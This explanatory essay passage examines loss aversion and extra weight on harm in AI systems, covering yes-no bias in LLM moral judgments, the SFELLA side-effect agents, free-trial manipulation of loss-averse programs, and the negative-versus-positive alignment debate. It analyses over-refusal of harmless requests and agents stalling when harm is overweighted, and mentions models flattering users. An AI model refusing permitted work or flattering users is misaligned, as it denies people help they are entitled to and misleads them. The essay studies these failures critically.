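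In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) traced the largest of these effects in ten newer models to superficial features of the question. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull toward "no" of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from the order of the options. A developer can avoid the problem by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model classify it. When Huang did this, two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored.

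In tests by Lee and colleagues, asking a model to state a moral principle before answering reduced double inaction, while asking it to argue against its own first answer increased it. But asking for a principle also made some models intervene in both versions, which is just as inconsistent.

A related drawback of caution is over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. None of these experiments measures it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' refusal rate for harmful requests has risen from almost zero to more than 97 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how often the same models refuse harmless ones.

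Even an accurate model could refuse many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 97 of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It refuses 999 harmless requests. If stricter training catches the last three harmful requests but doubles the error rate on harmless ones, the model refuses another 999 harmless requests, or 333 for each additional harmful request it stops. This is a good trade if the three requests were about nerve agents, but a poor one if they were about picking a cheap padlock. To find out which trade a developer has made, someone has to test the model on harmless requests as well.

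### Agents built to avoid side effects

Some researchers have built the asymmetry into agents on purpose. An agent told only to deliver bottles has no reason to care about the ones it breaks on the way. One remedy is to score side effects separately, then combine the scores so that a very bad result on any of them counts heavily. The designers of a method called SFELLA (short for split-function exponential log-loss aversion) took human loss aversion as one of their models for this. SFELLA transforms each score x and adds up the results:

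f(x) = ln(x + 1), if x is more than zero

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), if x is zero or less

For small scores the formula is nearly symmetrical: +0.1 becomes about +0.095 and −0.1 becomes about −0.105. But a loss of 1 counts 2.5 times as much as a gain of 1, and a loss of 3 counts nearly 14 times as much as a gain of 3, so no single λ describes the method. Similarly, people's bets showed little asymmetry until the sums were fairly large.

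The designers tested SFELLA in four small grid worlds. In two, the agent carries bottles it may drop, and in one of these the bottles break. In the third, it should close doors behind it, and in the fourth, it should move a box without pushing it into a corner. They compared SFELLA with an agent that adds its scores and with one that meets a minimum standard on side effects before pursuing its task. The table shows how well each performed after 5,000 rounds of practice.

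| World | Plain sum | SFELLA | Minimum standard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

These results come from a measure that the agents didn't see during training, which subtracts 50 points for every bottle left on the ground. The designers had thus already decided that side effects were very bad, so it isn't surprising that agents that gave side effects more weight did better.

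The curve may not be needed. When the designers multiplied the side-effect scores by 100, the plain sum reached 36.0, 43.6, 43.0 and 40.0, within 0.1 of the best result in every row of the table. But SFELLA did fairly well in three of the worlds without this adjustment, and it also made fewer mistakes while learning. During practice with breakable bottles it averaged 6.5, against 1.8 for the agent with the minimum standard and 1.5 for the plain sum. That would matter for a robot that has to learn among real bottles. The plain sum with the hundredfold weight averaged 6.1, though, so most of this benefit also came from giving side effects enough weight.

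Too much weight on harm can stop an agent from acting. The agent with the minimum standard sometimes stalled during training because every way of finishing the task seemed to risk a side effect. SFELLA can cause the same problem when there are many objectives. Suppose an action improves nine objectives by 1 each and worsens a tenth by 2. The plain sum is +7, but SFELLA scores the gains at 9 × 0.693 = 6.24 and the loss at −6.39, so the agent would do nothing. The designers suggest that an agent should ask a person for help whenever its loss-averse rule rejects an action that a plain sum would accept. This is sensible because those are the cases where the extra weight on harm changes the decision.

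The designers also compared SFELLA with an older formula, MORE, which limits how much good results can count. They added gold to a world where agents had to keep up their supplies of food and drink, and made the gold up to 16 times as valuable as food. At the highest value, the MORE agent spent 40 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, while the SFELLA agent spent 258, with a small loss of food and drink. Past a certain point, raising the value of gold made the MORE agent collect it less often. Both agents are loss averse, but only SFELLA keeps responding when a benefit becomes very large.

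### Turning a choice into a loss

A program with a λ above 1 can change its decision when someone moves the starting point, and other people often have an interest in doing so. Suppose a subscription costs £120 a year and is worth £80 to the woman. Buying it scores 80 − 1.96 × 120 = −155, so her program declines. The seller then offers a free trial. When the trial ends, the program counts the subscription as something she has. Cancelling saves £120 but gives up £80, which scores 120 − 1.96 × 80 = −37, so the program keeps the subscription and she loses £40 a year. It would keep the subscription even if the seller raised the price to £156.

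The seller only needs to know that the program is loss averse, which fits Gorman and Armstrong's warning about systems that learn people's biases but not their values. Once a seller finds that the trick works on one copy, they can use it on every customer who has the program. The conversational models Ge and colleagues tested were also more sensitive than people to whether a choice involved gains or losses, although those models are no longer current.

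A program with λ at 1 cancels after the trial, because cancelling saves £40 however the seller describes the choice. Another defence is to keep λ but fix the starting point, for example by always comparing a subscription with not having it, so that the free trial has no effect. But the program still refuses a subscription that costs £110 and is worth £200. The designer also has to choose the starting point. For the injured deer, it could be the present, in which the deer is alive, or what will happen if the driver does nothing. In one version of the story, these give opposite answers.

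*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing a bias from a model is an ethical choice, and suggests deciding which biases to keep by how well they work in practice. By that test, loss aversion does badly wherever a seller sets the starting point, but better when a program's information is unreliable.

### Caution without extra weight

The £150 bet makes money on average if the chance of winning is above 40 per cent. With a λ of 1.96, the program accepts only if it estimates the chance at above about 57 per cent. If its estimates are 15 points too optimistic, the bets it accepts will still gain a little on average. A program with a λ of 1 has no such protection, and when it picks the most attractive of many offers, it will tend to pick those whose odds it has overestimated. Protection against these errors is a good reason to give losses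 some extra weight.

However, λ provides the same margin whether the odds come from a coin or a salesman. A program that represents its own uncertainty can be more cautious about the salesman's odds than the coin's. If it assigns equal probability to a coin being fair and to it winning only 20 per cent of the time, its overall chance of winning is 35 per cent. The bet then averages (0.35 × £150) − (0.65 × £100) = −£12.50, so the program refuses it without giving losses any extra weight.

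A program that is cautious because of uncertainty and one that gives losses extra weight both refuse this bet. They behave differently once the uncertainty goes away:

| Situation | Equal weights | Weight of 1.96 on bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bet on the doubtful coin | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same bet after a check shows that the coin is fair | Accepts | Refuses |
| Most it would pay for the check | £12.50 | Nothing |
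| A certain pleasure of 10 along with a certain pain of 6 | Accepts | Declines |

The equal-weight program will pay for the check because there is an even chance that it reveals a bet worth £25. The other program has no use for the check because it would refuse the bet even if the coin were fair. A developer can give a trained model the same four questions. If the model's caution disappears when the facts are certain, the caution came from uncertainty. If the model still declines in the second and fourth rows, it probably gives bad outcomes extra weight. A model can be cautious for both reasons, in which case good information will make it less cautious but not neutral.

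Irreversible harm and uncertainty about what users want are both good reasons for caution, but neither requires a λ above 1. People who want AI systems to be loss averse often cite both. Suppose a program could delete an old folder. The user probably doesn't want it (a 90 per cent chance), in which case deleting it is a benefit of 1. But there is a 10 per cent chance that it holds her only copies of some family photographs, and losing them would be a harm of 20. Deleting the folder immediately scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Asking first, and deleting it only if she agrees, scores 0.9, so a program that weighs harm and benefit equally asks. If a backup reduced the harm to 1, deleting immediately would score 0.8, and the question might not be worth her time.

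However, a program can do this only if its model includes the possibility that the folder contains photographs. Extra weight on known harms doesn't help with a harm the model leaves out, but a general bias against changing things does, and a λ applied to any change from the present might. When a system estimates its own uncertainty poorly and has nobody to ask, a crude rule of this kind could work better than a precise calculation. The designer should then treat λ as a safety margin rather than as evidence about the user's welfare, and reduce it as the estimates improve.

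### Safe, modest futures and large, risky ones

The weight given to harm matters most when a system compares whole futures, for example when it advises on how fast to develop a dangerous technology. Suppose a modest future is certain to contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. A large future has an 80 per cent chance of containing 10,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, and a 20 per cent chance of containing 10,000 units of suffering and no happiness. On average, the large future contains 8,000 units of happiness and 2,800 of suffering. An empty future scores zero.

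| Weight on suffering | Modest future | Large future | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5,200 | Large |
| 2 | 80 | 2,400 | Large |
| 3 | 70 | −400 | Modest |
| 12 | −20 | −25,600 | Empty |

The modest future scores higher than the large one once the weight exceeds about 2.8. The average survey answers that Caviola and colleagues collected correspond to ratios between 1.5 and 4.5, so two systems that took their weights from different questions could make opposite recommendations. Above a weight of 10, even the modest future scores worse than nothing, and the system reaches the conclusion that, in Smart's view, discredited negative utilitarianism.

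The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A higher weight on suffering favours whichever future contains less of it, which is usually the smaller one because large futures usually contain more of everything. It doesn't favour safety as such. If the 20 per cent risk were of a painless extinction instead, the large future would contain only 800 units of suffering on average. At a weight of 9, it would still score higher than the modest one, by 800 to 10.

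A system that copies people's loss aversion, with the present as its starting point, treats extinction as the loss of everything people now have and multiplies that loss by the loss-aversion factor λ. A system that gives extra weight to suffering adds no weight to a painless extinction, because it involves no suffering. The two policies can therefore lead to different judgments about extinction, the risk that most worries many people who work on AI safety, even though either could be described as "giving more weight to bad outcomes".

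### Does alignment research attend too much to harm?

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the University of Oxford, think that alignment research as a whole has this asymmetry. Most of this work is meant to stop AI systems from doing harm, through refusals, filters and tests for dangerous behaviour. They call this negative alignment and compare it to negative utilitarianism, since both put avoiding bad things ahead of promoting good ones. They propose adding "positive alignment", which means developing systems that stay safe and also help people to flourish.

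Laukkonen and colleagues mainly argue that a system can avoid every prohibited harm and still not be very useful. It may flatter its users, or give quick answers to people who would be better off understanding the problem. If a medical assistant never mentions a useful treatment, the patient stays ill, and a test that looks only for harmful answers would miss the failure. They add that developers can't list every possible harm in advance, especially as systems do more on their own. A system that aimed at people's wellbeing might avoid harms that nobody had listed. They support this with an analogy from psychology, where methods for building people's strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. This makes the idea worth testing, but it is weak evidence about how training affects a language model.

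There are good reasons to begin with harm, and Laukkonen and colleagues accept several of them. People who disagree about the good life can usually agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone build a bomb, so developers can tell more easily whether they have succeeded. A system that can't reliably follow simple instructions is also unlikely to manage something as complicated as human flourishing. A mistaken idea of flourishing could also do harm if a system nudged millions of users toward the life its developers admired. Laukkonen and colleagues would reduce this danger by letting users and communities choose the goals, including the option of a system that just follows instructions. That helps, but some users may choose a system that flatters them, and flattery is the fault Laukkonen and colleagues complain about.

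They are more convincing when they say that a focus on harm isn't neutral. A model that refuses to explain how to make bombs may still help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently, because its developers have decided which harms count. Developers need to justify a list of prohibited harms with the same kind of argument they would need for a list of goods.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about why the field concentrates on harm. If it does so because harm is easier to define and measure, better measures of wellbeing should shift some effort toward benefits, just as checking the coin changes the equal-weight program's decision. If researchers would still put harm first when they could measure both equally well, they are giving harm extra weight and need a moral argument for doing so.
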